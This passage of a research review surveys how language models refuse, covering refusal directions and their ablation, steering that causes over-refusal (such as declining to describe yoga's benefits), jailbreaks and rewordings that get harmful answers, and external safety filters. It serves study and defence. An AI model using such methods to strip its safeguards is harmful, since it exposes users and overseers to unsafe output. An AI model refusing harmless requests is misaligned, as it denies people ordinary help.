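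They tested the chosen direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless new prompts. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and typically answered the harmless ones. Ablation reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers, while steering made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

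The intervention had little effect on general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to what models refuse to discuss. The most consistent side effect, though small, therefore appeared on questions near the refusal boundary.

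In some models, the effect of removing the refusal direction also depended on the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). On 159 other harmful requests, Llama 2 7B without its refusal direction gave harmful answers 80 per cent of the time with no system prompt, but only 23 per cent of the time with its default one. For Llama 2 70B, the rate fell from 63 to 4 per cent. In the Qwen models, the system prompt changed the rate by at most 10 percentage points. A single direction therefore accounts for much less of Llama 2's refusal behaviour when the system prompt is present. Further analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the wording of the system prompts does not fully explain the difference between the two model families.

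Arditi and colleagues describe their result as closer to an existence proof than a careful study of how best to find the refusal direction. They also leave open whether the direction represents harm, danger, or something that doesn't correspond to any concept people can name.

### Many directions can cross the same boundary

Suppose the refusal score is linear, s = w·x + b, where w has length one. Steering with strength α along a direction v of length one changes the score by α(w·v). Any direction at an angle of less than 90 degrees to w will therefore cause refusal if α is large enough, so successful steering along one direction cannot show that the model has only one refusal direction.

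In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. They looked for directions that raised the probability of refusal when added and lowered it when ablated, with little effect on harmless requests. They studied seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with up to 14 billion parameters.

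The optimised directions changed refusal about as well as the difference in means, or better, and had fewer side effects. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA without intervention, 52.8 after ablation of the difference in means, and 56.7 after ablation of the optimised direction. Across the seven models, the optimised directions reduced the drop in score by 40 per cent on average. Part of the drop therefore came from using the difference in means and was not a necessary result of changing refusal.

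Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole sets of directions. A *cone* consists of every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ

in which b₁ to bₖ are directions at right angles to each other and no λ is negative. They tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. Every model had cones of up to five dimensions whose directions influenced refusal, although more of the sampled directions performed poorly as the number of dimensions grew. Within the Qwen family, the decline was faster in smaller models.

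A five-dimensional cone does not necessarily mean that a model has five refusal mechanisms. In the linear example, only one direction, w, matters. Suppose w is an equal mixture of five directions at right angles to each other. Each of the five then has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with w, and every other direction in their cone has a cosine at least that large. Steering along any direction in the cone therefore works, though it may need a push up to 2.2 times as strong as a push along w.

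Ablation is a more demanding test. Removing one of the five directions in this example removes only a fifth of the signal along w, so clear refusals would remain. The cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found also worked under ablation, so the linear example can't easily account for them.

Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether the directions work independently. Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers can mix them. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. They therefore call two directions *representationally independent* only if ablating either one does not change the cosine between the activations and the other at any layer. They found several directions that approximately met this condition. Ablating more of these directions together had a larger effect in Gemma 2 2B, which is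 better evidence for separate mechanisms than the cones alone.

Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all the directions towards the same sample replies, which they had produced by intervening on the difference in means. They acknowledge that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

Steering can produce activations that no prompt reaches, so a direction might influence refusal without playing any role in ordinary use. Wollschläger and colleagues found prompts that greatly weakened the presence of at least one independent direction in the activations. These prompts got harmful answers in 36 per cent of cases, about as often as ablating the direction did.

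### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides safety. For example, a text model can't taste a soup, and it can't answer a question that leaves out necessary information. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concerned safety, content policy or professional advice. Four concerned requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond the model's abilities or based on treating it as human, and the last was over-refusal.

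In Gemma, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. The safety and policy directions were more similar to each other than to the directions for missing information or abilities.

Joad and colleagues steered each model along each direction and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Each group contained 50 prompts that the unsteered model normally refused and 50 that it answered. The unsteered model therefore got half of the prompts wrong, which makes this test harder than one with only clear cases.

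The directions had very similar effects despite their different angles. In Gemma, the refusal rate rose from 50 per cent to between 92 and 100 per cent on harmful prompts, and from 50 per cent to between 93 and 100 per cent on harmless ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as one control, with nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

The similarity is partly a ceiling effect. Once a model refuses almost everything, any two directions will appear to have the same trade-off. The few results below the ceiling are more informative. Steering Llama along the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 65 per cent of harmful prompts and 70 per cent of harmless ones, so the two rates rose together there too. Joad and colleagues report that both rates rose in parallel as they increased the steering strength.

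However, the trade-off can vary with the direction used. Wollschläger and colleagues tested their optimised directions on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound harmful. At any level of over-refusal, their directions made models refuse more of the harmful prompts than the difference in means did. The 11 directions of Joad and colleagues were all differences in means, which may be one reason they behaved so similarly.

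Accuracy on the 200 prompts is (R + 1 − O)/2, where R is the share of harmful prompts the model refused and O is the share of harmless prompts it refused. Accuracy started at 50 per cent by design and stayed between 47.5 and 53.5 per cent for every combination of model and direction. Steering therefore made the models more likely to refuse, but hardly better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

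### A shared core

Directions with a cosine of about 0.5 can have the same effect if they share a component. Suppose that each of the 11 directions has a cosine of 0.7 with a shared direction w, and that their remaining components are at right angles to w and to one another. The cosine between any two is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, within the typical range that Joad and colleagues measured. Steering along any of them moves the activation along w 70 per cent as far as steering along w itself, so steering 1.4 times as strongly makes up the difference.

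In ablation, scaling up a direction can't make up for a poor match with the refusal signal. If an activation's refusal signal lies along w, ablating one of the 11 directions removes only 49 per cent of it. Averaging all 11 directions mostly cancels out the parts they don't share. The average has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with w, so ablating it removes 91 per cent of the signal.

The experiments show a similar pattern. Joad and colleagues measured how often ablating each direction turned a refusal of a harmful prompt into an answer, and did the same for a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds:

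| Model | Range across 11 single-kind directions | Median | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 1–74% | 7% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14–39% | 20% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0–14% | 1% | 81% |

Ablating a safety direction also left refusal rates of 30 to 50 per cent on the four kinds of request that involve missing information, missing abilities or treating the model as human, so these refusals seem to depend partly on something outside that direction. Joad and colleagues report that the same kind of ablation nearly eliminated refusals of safety prompts. But in the experiment shown in the table, ablating the general safety direction reversed only 2 to 14 per cent of refusals. These two results are difficult to reconcile unless the prompts or settings differed substantially.

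The directions did affect what the models wrote. When steered along the direction for questions that treat the model as human, the models stressed that they were not people. The direction for incomplete requests produced brief expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to examine what the directions had in common. For each kind of refusal, they selected the ten latents that most often distinguished refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. These latents closely reconstructed the corresponding directions, with average cosines of 0.85 to 0.97. A small group of latents appeared across many kinds of refusal, while many others appeared in only one or a few.

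This suggests that a short explanation can describe the tendency to refuse, but that explaining the reason for a refusal takes a longer one. The labels on the latents are uncertain, though, because another language model helped write them, and some shared latents have labels about harm in one dataset and about missing abilities in another. Joad and colleagues also read the latents only at the token just before the reply, so they may have missed earlier steps that led to the refusal.

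### Refusals on instruction

A model can also refuse because someone told it to. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compared such "general" refusals with refusals that come from safety training. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B declined to compare nuclear fission with nuclear fusion because the prompt told it to refuse every request.

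Wang and colleagues define the *steering dimensionality* of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that can reliably produce and suppress it. Adding directions should improve control up to that number and make little difference beyond it. The team tested one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 200 pairs of contrasting examples for each kind of refusal and three methods of extracting directions. Each setting had 50 prompts, with three replies per prompt. A reply counted as a success only if it showed the intended change and was coherent.

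One direction was enough to control safety refusals in both models. This is compatible with the cones, because many other directions can work too. Wang and colleagues found that different extraction methods gave different directions with comparable effects.

Five directions were not enough to control general refusals. In Llama, the effect of steering levelled off at about three directions, but ablation failed in all four test settings. In Qwen, ablation changed refusals but also made the replies less coherent. Ablating the directions for safety refusals barely reduced general refusals in either model. Similarly, some non-safety refusals persisted after ablation in the study of 11 kinds of refusal.

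These results don't establish that general refusal needs more than five dimensions, because Wang and colleagues measured safety and general refusals differently. For safety refusals, they compared activations at the end of harmful and harmless prompts, before any reply. For general refusals, they compared activations at the end of completed replies that either refused or complied. A direction that describes a finished refusal may not be the one that caused the model to start refusing. Using the same extraction point for both would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

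### Recognising harm and refusing

The original contrast between harmful and harmless prompts cannot separate recognising that a request is harmful from refusing it, because the two nearly always occur together on clear cases. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied cases where one occurs without the other, in chat models from the Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

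The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with formatting added by the chat system. At each position, they averaged the activations separately for harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for prompts that the model wrongly answered or refused.

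Zhao and colleagues studied harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused. At the end of the instruction, these prompts were closer to others that matched them in harmfulness. At the end of the whole prompt, they were grouped by whether the model answered or refused. They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal strong.

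An explanation of these mistakes needs at least two quantities, the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal. "The model refuses what it represents as harmful" is accurate for clear cases but wrong for an over-refusal where the harmfulness signal is low. Adding the refusal signal corrects the prediction but doesn't explain why the two signals disagree.

Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Some of the difference may arise because the two directions come from different tokens. *HARC* (2026) further supports the distinction, finding separable harmfulness and refusal directions in both the prompt and the reply.

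Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering couldn't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request such as making a cake, the model answered "No" without steering. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

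The test shows that the directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that steering along the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged. "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a word that models use to refuse. In another example, where the request was to make a bomb, steering along the refusal direction gave "No" instead of the correct "Certainly". Steering may therefore simply make refusal words more likely, whatever the question.

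Zhao and colleagues accept much of this point in comments on a LessWrong post about the work. They describe the direction's effect as "more shallow" than a decision to decline, because it directly produces words associated with refusal. They add that without the forced choice, a steered model sometimes ignores the question and declines, and sometimes gives an answer similar to "No".

The post also reports that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. If so, an explanation of why a model treats one request as dangerous may not apply to a request in another category, even though the same intervention can make the model refuse both.

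### Features that interact or lie dormant

The experiments so far mostly treat refusal as a sum of contributions along directions. Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for sets of sparse autoencoder latents that cause refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found evidence that latents interact non-linearly, so the effect of changing several together may differ from the sum of their separate effects. They also found redundant latents that stay dormant unless earlier ones are suppressed.

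Such redundancy can mislead experimenters who change one component at a time. Suppose that latent A normally causes a refusal and latent B becomes active only if A is inactive. Suppressing A alone has no visible effect, because B then causes the refusal. Suppressing B alone has no effect either, because A is still active. An experimenter who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters, although suppressing both would change the response.

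Latent A alone explains why the model refused the original prompt, since latent B was inactive. But an explanation must also include B to predict what happens when A is weaker. A short explanation of a single refusal can therefore be correct and still give the wrong prediction for a nearby prompt.

### Moving a response and explaining it

Under the tangent approximation, a push along u changes the outcome when its strength α reaches about −s/(u·∇s), where s is the score and ∇s is its gradient. If a much larger push changes the outcome, the experimenter learns that the direction influences refusal, but learns little about the original score or what produced it.

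In the worked example, s = 8h − 6hc − 3, the refusal direction lies entirely along harmfulness, h. The two borderline requests both have h = 0.8, so they have the same position along this direction. They are on opposite sides of the boundary because they contain different amounts of benign context, c. A push along h can move either request across the boundary, even though h doesn't explain why they started on different sides.

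A real refusal direction does predict outcomes, since activations at the end of the prompt are grouped by whether the model refuses. But "the model refused because its refusal signal was high" applies to almost every refusal and doesn't explain what raised the signal. The direction's predictive power may also be limited near the boundary. With harm held fixed, Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found no single direction that clearly separated refusing from complying on 70 prompts (AUROC about 0.73, against about 0.85 for a probe that used all directions).

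Some tools can also be more informative on borderline prompts. The LessWrong post *Finding features causally upstream of refusal* describes a method for tracing what leads to a refusal. One of its authors commented that the method probably doesn't give very interpretable features for prompts far from the border, and that a large refusal gradient might be a good way to identify borderline prompts. This fits the worked example, where context has almost no effect on the refusal probability in clear cases. However, the author also thinks results near the border are quite sensitive to phrasing, and the post used only hand-crafted prompts.

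Steering could reveal more about the boundary if researchers measured the smallest push that changes each response. In the worked example, the outcome changes at h = 3/(8 − 6c), so the threshold is 0.38 without benign context, 0.68 when c is 0.6, and 0.94 when c is 0.8. Researchers who recorded the smallest push for many requests would find that it depended on context as well as harmfulness, which an all-or-nothing test with the same direction does not show.

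## Behavioural tests on prompts near the refusal threshold

Finding the smallest change to a model's activations that alters its response requires access to those activations. For most frontier models, outsiders can only send prompts and read the replies. They can still look for the refusal boundary by repeating a prompt, rewording it, or comparing its reply with the reply to a near-identical prompt that should be answered differently.

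### Sending the same prompt again

If a model refuses a prompt with probability p, the chance that n independent runs include both outcomes is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model refuses a prompt 95 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing at least one non-refusal is 19 per cent with 4 runs and 64 per cent with 20. The share of prompts that "flip" in a study therefore partly depends on how many times the researchers ran each prompt. Estimating the refusal rate takes more runs than most studies use. If the true rate is one half, 20 runs can easily give anything from 6 to 14 refusals.

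At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely next token. If the first token determines whether the model refuses, it will refuse a prompt with a refusal probability of 55 per cent every time, so stable replies at temperature zero are not evidence of a large margin. When Larsen raised the temperature from 0 to 1, the share of prompts with mixed labels across five runs rose from 5–12 per cent to 13–24 per cent, depending on the model. Some of the mixed labels at temperature zero arose because the model that judged the replies was inconsistent. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, but the judge gave mixed labels for 9 of those prompts.

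In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six commercial models available in August 2026, each on 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks. Jordan then sent every refused prompt four more times, except the clearly harmful ones. Between 2 per cent (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 15 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of these prompts got both refusals and answers. These figures are rough because the two judge models disagreed most about borderline replies. GPT-5.6 Sol's share ranged from 1 to 29 per cent, depending on how Jordan counted the disputed replies.

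### Rewording a refused prompt

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The study began with 66 requests for malicious material, such as ransom notes and keylogger code, that GPT-4.1 had refused, and 65 that GPT-4o had refused. It then tested 25 rewordings of each request, such as ones that gave the model a role or presented the request as hypothetical. GPT-4.1 refused 94.7 per cent of the reworded prompts and GPT-4o refused 95.6 per cent. Yet for 32 per cent of the original requests to GPT-4.1 and 28 per cent of those to GPT-4o, the model answered at least one rewording in part or in full.

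These figures are compatible because an average does not show how the exceptions are spread. Suppose that a model receives 25 rewordings of each of 100 requests and answers 100 of the 2,500 prompts, which makes the refusal rate 96 per cent:

| Where the 100 answers fall | Requests with at least one answer | Entropy of all replies together | Average entropy per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 answers for each of 4 requests | 4% | 0.24 | 0 |
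| 4 answers for each of 25 requests | 25% | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 1 answer for each of 100 requests | 100% | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The entropy columns use the measure that Heverin calls *Refusal Boundary Entropy*. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of refusals, partial answers and full answers among a set of replies, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

Entropy is zero when all the replies are of one kind and 1.58 when the three kinds are equally common. For all replies together, it was 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.29 for GPT-4o. As the table shows, this pooled figure does not indicate how many requests are unstable, so the entropy of each request is more useful. The median across requests was zero for both models. Entropy measures only how mixed the replies are, so a request that the model refused in its original form but answered in all 25 rewordings would score zero.

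The real results are closest to the middle row. GPT-4.1 gave 87 full or partial answers to 21 requests, about four each. If every reworded prompt had been equally likely to get an answer, about 74 per cent of the requests would have received at least one. The instability was therefore concentrated in certain requests, and the kind of material requested helps to identify them. GPT-4.1 answered 24 per cent of the reworded prompts for ransomware text but none of those for malware code. The style of rewording had a weak effect.

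Some of the rewordings also asked for less than the original prompt. One style added limits, such as asking for a description without operational detail, and another asked for concepts instead of procedures. A model that refuses the original and answers the milder version may be handling both requests correctly.

### Chance or wording?

Heverin reports no repeated runs of the same reworded prompt, so the results cannot separate the effect of wording from chance. For one request, let pⱼ be the refusal probability under wording j, and let p̄ be the average over all wordings. The total variance of the outcome then splits into two parts:

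p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + variance of pⱼ across wordings

The total variance in refusals is the sum of sampling noise and sensitivity to wording. Suppose a request has many wordings and the model refuses each of them half the time. The variance is 0.25, all from sampling noise. If the model instead always refuses half of the wordings and never refuses the other half, the variance is still 0.25, but it all comes from wording. The two cases look the same with one reply per wording but are easy to tell apart with five.

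Testing how a prompt's content affects refusals also requires varying its wording. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more requests after a statement that a lawyer or a supreme court was asking. To check that the phrasing was not responsible, the paper tried other statements of the same length and style. The effect remained, but its size sometimes changed. Apertus, for example, gave 34 refusals out of 200 with the original lawyer statement and 57 with the new one.

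Earlier turns can move the boundary even when the prompt stays the same. Jordan asked models for a single negative opinion about a type of institution, either at the start of a conversation or after the model had declined a more extreme version of the request. The earlier exchange raised Claude Opus 5's rate of answering from 29 to 66 per cent but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 25 to 2 per cent. The two models answered at similar rates when the question came first, so tests on isolated prompts would have missed this difference.

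### Matched pairs

Unlike rewording, which tests whether a model is unaffected by differences that should not matter, matched pairs test whether it responds to differences that should. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues proposed *contrast sets*, which are groups of test examples that differ slightly, usually in a way that changes the correct answer. For refusals, a pair might consist of a question about killing a computer process and one about killing a person. A model that refuses both may be reacting to the word "kill", which testing only one of the questions would not reveal.

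XSTest, the first benchmark devoted to over-refusal, appeared in 2023 and contained 250 handwritten safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones. OR-Bench later expanded the approach to 80,000 prompts. Recent models refuse too few XSTest prompts for the benchmark to locate their refusal boundaries. The six models that Jordan tested refused only 0.4 to 2.8 per cent of its prompts, compared with 15 to 45 per cent of those in FalseReject, a newer set.

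*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models on 47 sets of three protein-design tasks. In one set, the tasks were to design molecules that bind to a human protein, a tuberculosis protein and a bacterial toxin. Refusal rates across all the prompts ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent, but models that refused more were not always better at distinguishing risky prompts from harmless ones. The study measured this ability with Youden's J, which is the share of risky prompts that a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.79, but ranked seventh by refusal rate.

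The three versions of a task are not perfectly matched. In the example above, the prompts about the human protein and the toxin also name different software and set different targets for binding strength. Weidener and colleagues checked that length and vocabulary did not differ systematically between risk levels, which supports comparing averages across levels but not comparing prompts within a single set. Half of the 18 frontier models tended to give hedged, partial help on the riskiest tasks, which a simple count of refusals misses.

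A larger rewriting experiment by Jordan suggests that whether a request seeks something usable or only an explanation is a good predictor of whether models will answer it near the boundary. Jordan took requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, that models had both refused and answered on repeated runs, and tested versions of 265 of them that asked for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the new versions on all four runs, compared with about 29 expected if rewriting had made no difference. Jordan notes that the experiment lacks a control that changes the wording but still asks for something usable. The distinction also does not explain why a model refused the original request on some runs and answered it on others.

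### Searching for over-refusal near the boundary

Handwriting borderline prompts is slow, and most automatically generated ones turn out to be easy. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* uses a model's activations to choose better candidates. The method, called RASS, works in four steps:

1. A language model writes harmful requests in seven languages, then rewrites each one as several harmless requests that still look suspicious.
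2. For each language, the researchers pick 120 of the rewritten prompts that several models commonly refuse.
3. They compute a steering vector from the average activation for harmful prompts to the average for these 120, after compressing the activations to a few dimensions.
4. They remove any remaining prompts that are still harmful, then score the rest by how closely the shift from harmful original to harmless rewrite matches that vector. They keep the 100 highest scorers for each language and category.

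The MORBench benchmark contains 8,400 prompts across seven languages and 12 categories, such as privacy, hate and malware. One prompt asks for a humorous picture of a politician that respects the person's rights. Both Llama 2 7B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 refused it.

The selection worked well for some models. Llama 2 7B refused 6 per cent of the English prompts in the unselected pool but 61 per cent of those in MORBench. The rate rose from about 6 per cent to 33 and 36 per cent for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, respectively. The other five models, from the DeepSeek-R1, Baichuan2 and ChatGLM3 families, refused at most 9 per cent of MORBench. The Llama 2 models refused between 0 and 16 per cent of the prompts in Chinese, Italian, French and Japanese, so the method found far fewer difficult prompts outside English.

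The paper describes the selected prompts as close to the safety boundary. In its plots, they lie between the harmful and harmless clusters, but the score measures the direction of a shift, not the probability of refusal. A harmless prompt that a model refuses every time could score highly despite being far from that model's decision boundary. Repeated runs would show which prompts are borderline.

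The researchers also trained models to answer such prompts. This lowered Llama 2's refusal rate on MORBench from 32.6 to 31.8 per cent, compared with 32.3 per cent after training on randomly chosen prompts. Qwen2.5's rate fell from 25.4 to 23.9 per cent, compared with 24.7 per cent after training on random prompts. On a separate test of about a thousand prompts, the advantage over random selection was 1.3 percentage points for both models, which is about one standard error for a rate measured on that many prompts. The evidence that RASS helps find over-refusals is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps fix them.

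### When the outcome depends on the chain of thought

Reasoning models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of intermediate reasoning, before they reply. Since the model samples this text too, the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and then to a different outcome. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, measured how much of the variation in outcomes comes from differences in the reasoning. They gave four open models 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, generated five chains of thought per prompt, and sampled five replies from each chain. One of the four, GPT-OSS-20B, also scored every reply, including its own, from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

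For each prompt, they calculated the standard deviation of all 25 scores, then the average standard deviation among replies that shared a chain. These are the averages over all prompts:

| Model | Given only the prompt | Given the prompt and a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
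| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The spread fell by 38 to 93 per cent once the chain was fixed. The smaller falls are weaker evidence of the chain's influence than they seem, because standard deviations tend to be lower in small groups. Suppose a prompt has 25 replies, five from each of five chains, and one reply scores 1 by chance while the rest score 0. The standard deviation across all 25 replies is 0.20. Within the chain that produced the odd reply it is 0.40, and within the other four it is zero, so the average within a chain is 0.08. The spread has fallen by 59 per cent although the chain had no influence. The fall for GPT-OSS-20B is larger than this effect would produce.

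Individual prompts give more convincing evidence. When asked to teach someone identity theft, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused in all ten runs from each of three chains and complied in all ten runs from each of the other two. With chains in place of wordings in the earlier formula, the total variance of 0.24 is all between chains.

When a model refuses a prompt 60 per cent of the time, an explanation that mentions only the prompt can be correct about the probability of refusal, but it cannot determine whether the model will refuse on a particular run. Always predicting refusal would be right 60 per cent of the time, and more detail about the prompt would not improve that accuracy. To predict a particular reply, the explanation also has to include the reasoning that the model happened to write on that run.

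In the same model, the first sentence of the chain of thought often determined whether the model complied. When the chain began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the average compliance score over 15 runs was 0.98. When it began "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the score was 0. The paper lists 28 openings across six prompts. In nine, the model describes a user or someone else asking for the material, and none of these scored above 0.07. Scores for openings that treat the task as the model's own varied much more, from 0.18 to 0.99 in most cases. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate large differences, so the pattern may not hold more widely. It also doesn't explain why the model began with one sentence rather than the other.

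In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome developed more gradually over the chain of thought. Three of the four models had learned to reason by imitating a larger model, and none was a frontier model, so the importance of the first sentence may result from that training.

### Refusals from outside the model

Some providers of current frontier systems run a separate classifier that can stop a request before or during the reply, so not all refusals come from the model. When Jordan sent the 7,664 benchmark prompts to Claude Opus 5, the classifier blocked 794 and the model itself refused 790. On the harder part of OR-Bench, about three quarters of the refusals came from the classifier. The model's activations cannot explain these blocks.

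Classifier boundaries can also be sensitive to details that should not matter. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two rules for how many decisions an AI system could make without human review. One rule allowed a fixed share, and the other was a gamble between a high share and a low one. A safety filter refused the task on 89 per cent of calls to Claude Opus 5.5 when the gamble came first, but on only 1 per cent when the fixed share came first. Assuming each order was used equally often, order explains 78 per cent of the variance in refusals. The rest is due to chance and other differences between calls, such as the size of the fixed share.

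The two previous Claude models in the study, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, refused none of these tasks. In a simple betting game, the order of the options did not affect the average choices of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Frontier models can therefore be very stable on ordinary choices even when a filter around one of them is unstable. Mikaelson and colleagues could not explain the filter's reactions because it returned no reason.

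Other filters do return a reason. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, recorded 3,696 refusals from four Claude models, and 99.4 per cent of them cited restrictions on cyber content. These messages identify the rule that the filter applied but not the part of the prompt that triggered it.

Weidener and colleagues found that changing the system prompt moved the refusal rates of two Claude models by at most 7 percentage points, but moved those of three models from other providers by 27 to 87 points. The Claude models' stability is a possible sign of filtering, because a filter that mainly reacts to the user's request would produce it.

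### Three causes of instability

Repeated runs of one prompt measure *sampling noise*, provided that the judge is consistent. If noise is the only cause of differences between runs, nothing in the prompt explains them, and a good explanation predicts how likely each outcome is. The noise still matters for safety because users can retry a prompt. Among prompts that got at least one full answer in Larsen's study, a user would typically have needed only two attempts to get one.

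A model shows *sensitivity to wording* when its refusal probability differs between prompts that ask for the same thing. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) found that small open models refuse some harmless requests because of a single word. Replacing the most influential word also made the models refuse harmful requests less often, though their replies became only slightly more harmful.

Training may partly explain why models refuse harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on stock refusal phrases with models trained only on reasons for refusing. The models trained on stock phrases refused more harmless requests, and removing a single risky word changed their behaviour more. An accurate explanation of their refusals would have to include such words, even if a person would consider them irrelevant.

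*Ambiguity in the policy* arises when the developer's rules conflict or leave a case open, so that there is no agreed right answer. Repeated runs and rewording cannot detect it. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested five OpenAI models against the company's published rules. Cases in which all five broke the rules were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where models disagreed most, and the rules conflicted in some of these scenarios. Three frontier models judged whether replies followed the rules and agreed only moderately, partly because they interpreted the wording differently.

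Ambiguity may also explain some of the instability within a single model. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B gave unstable replies to 89 per cent of 112 requests involving copyright, but to none of 15 involving self-harm. Larsen suggests that the model did not clearly classify reproducing copyrighted text as harmful or harmless. But a small model may also give a partial answer because it has memorised only part of the text.

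A test of all three causes would use several wordings of each request, several runs of each wording, and several people who independently judge what the policy requires. If the judges disagree about a request, a change in the model's response is not clearly an error, even if the change has a simple explanation. A model may also respond consistently to a request that the policy leaves open, so stable behaviour does not show that the policy is clear.

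## Traces of why a single prompt was answered or refused

Repeated runs and rewordings can show that a prompt is borderline, but not what happened inside the model when it replied. Several recent methods trace a single response through the model's activations. They often find a short explanation for one prompt, which suggests that behaviour near a boundary is not always too complicated to explain. It is less clear whether the explanations of many prompts can be combined into a short explanation of the whole model.

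### Undoing a jailbreak one change at a time

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, introduce LOCA, a method for explaining why a particular jailbreak worked. It starts from a harmful request that the model refused and a jailbreak version of it that the model answered. LOCA then looks for a few changes to the jailbreak's activations at one layer that make the model refuse again:

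1. Match each token of the jailbreak to a token of the original request. If the jailbreak is longer, LOCA repeats tokens of the original until the lengths agree. The formatting tokens that follow the request are the same in both prompts and match one to one.
2. Consider every combination of a token and a sparse autoencoder latent. For each, estimate what would happen if the token's activation took on the matched token's value along that latent's direction.
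3. Make the change that should bring the model's prediction closest to its prediction for the original request.
4. Run the model again with this change in place, recompute all the estimates, and repeat up to 20 times.

The predictions in steps 2 and 3 concern only the first token of the reply. Let p be the probabilities of the possible first tokens for the original request, and q the probabilities for the altered jailbreak. LOCA measures the gap between them by the KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the two are identical. If v is a latent's direction, h the jailbreak's activation and h′ the matched activation from the original, the estimated effect of a change is

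(∇KL · v) × ((h′ − h) · v)

The first factor is the slope of the KL divergence along v, and the second is how far the change moves the activation. This tangent approximation avoids running the model separately for each of the millions of possible changes.

Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on four chat models. The table shows how many changes it needed on average before the model's likeliest first token matched the one for the refused request:

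| Model | Average number of changes | Where in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6–8 | Early layers |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 | From layer 36 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 10 | Layer 22 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | Layer 10 |

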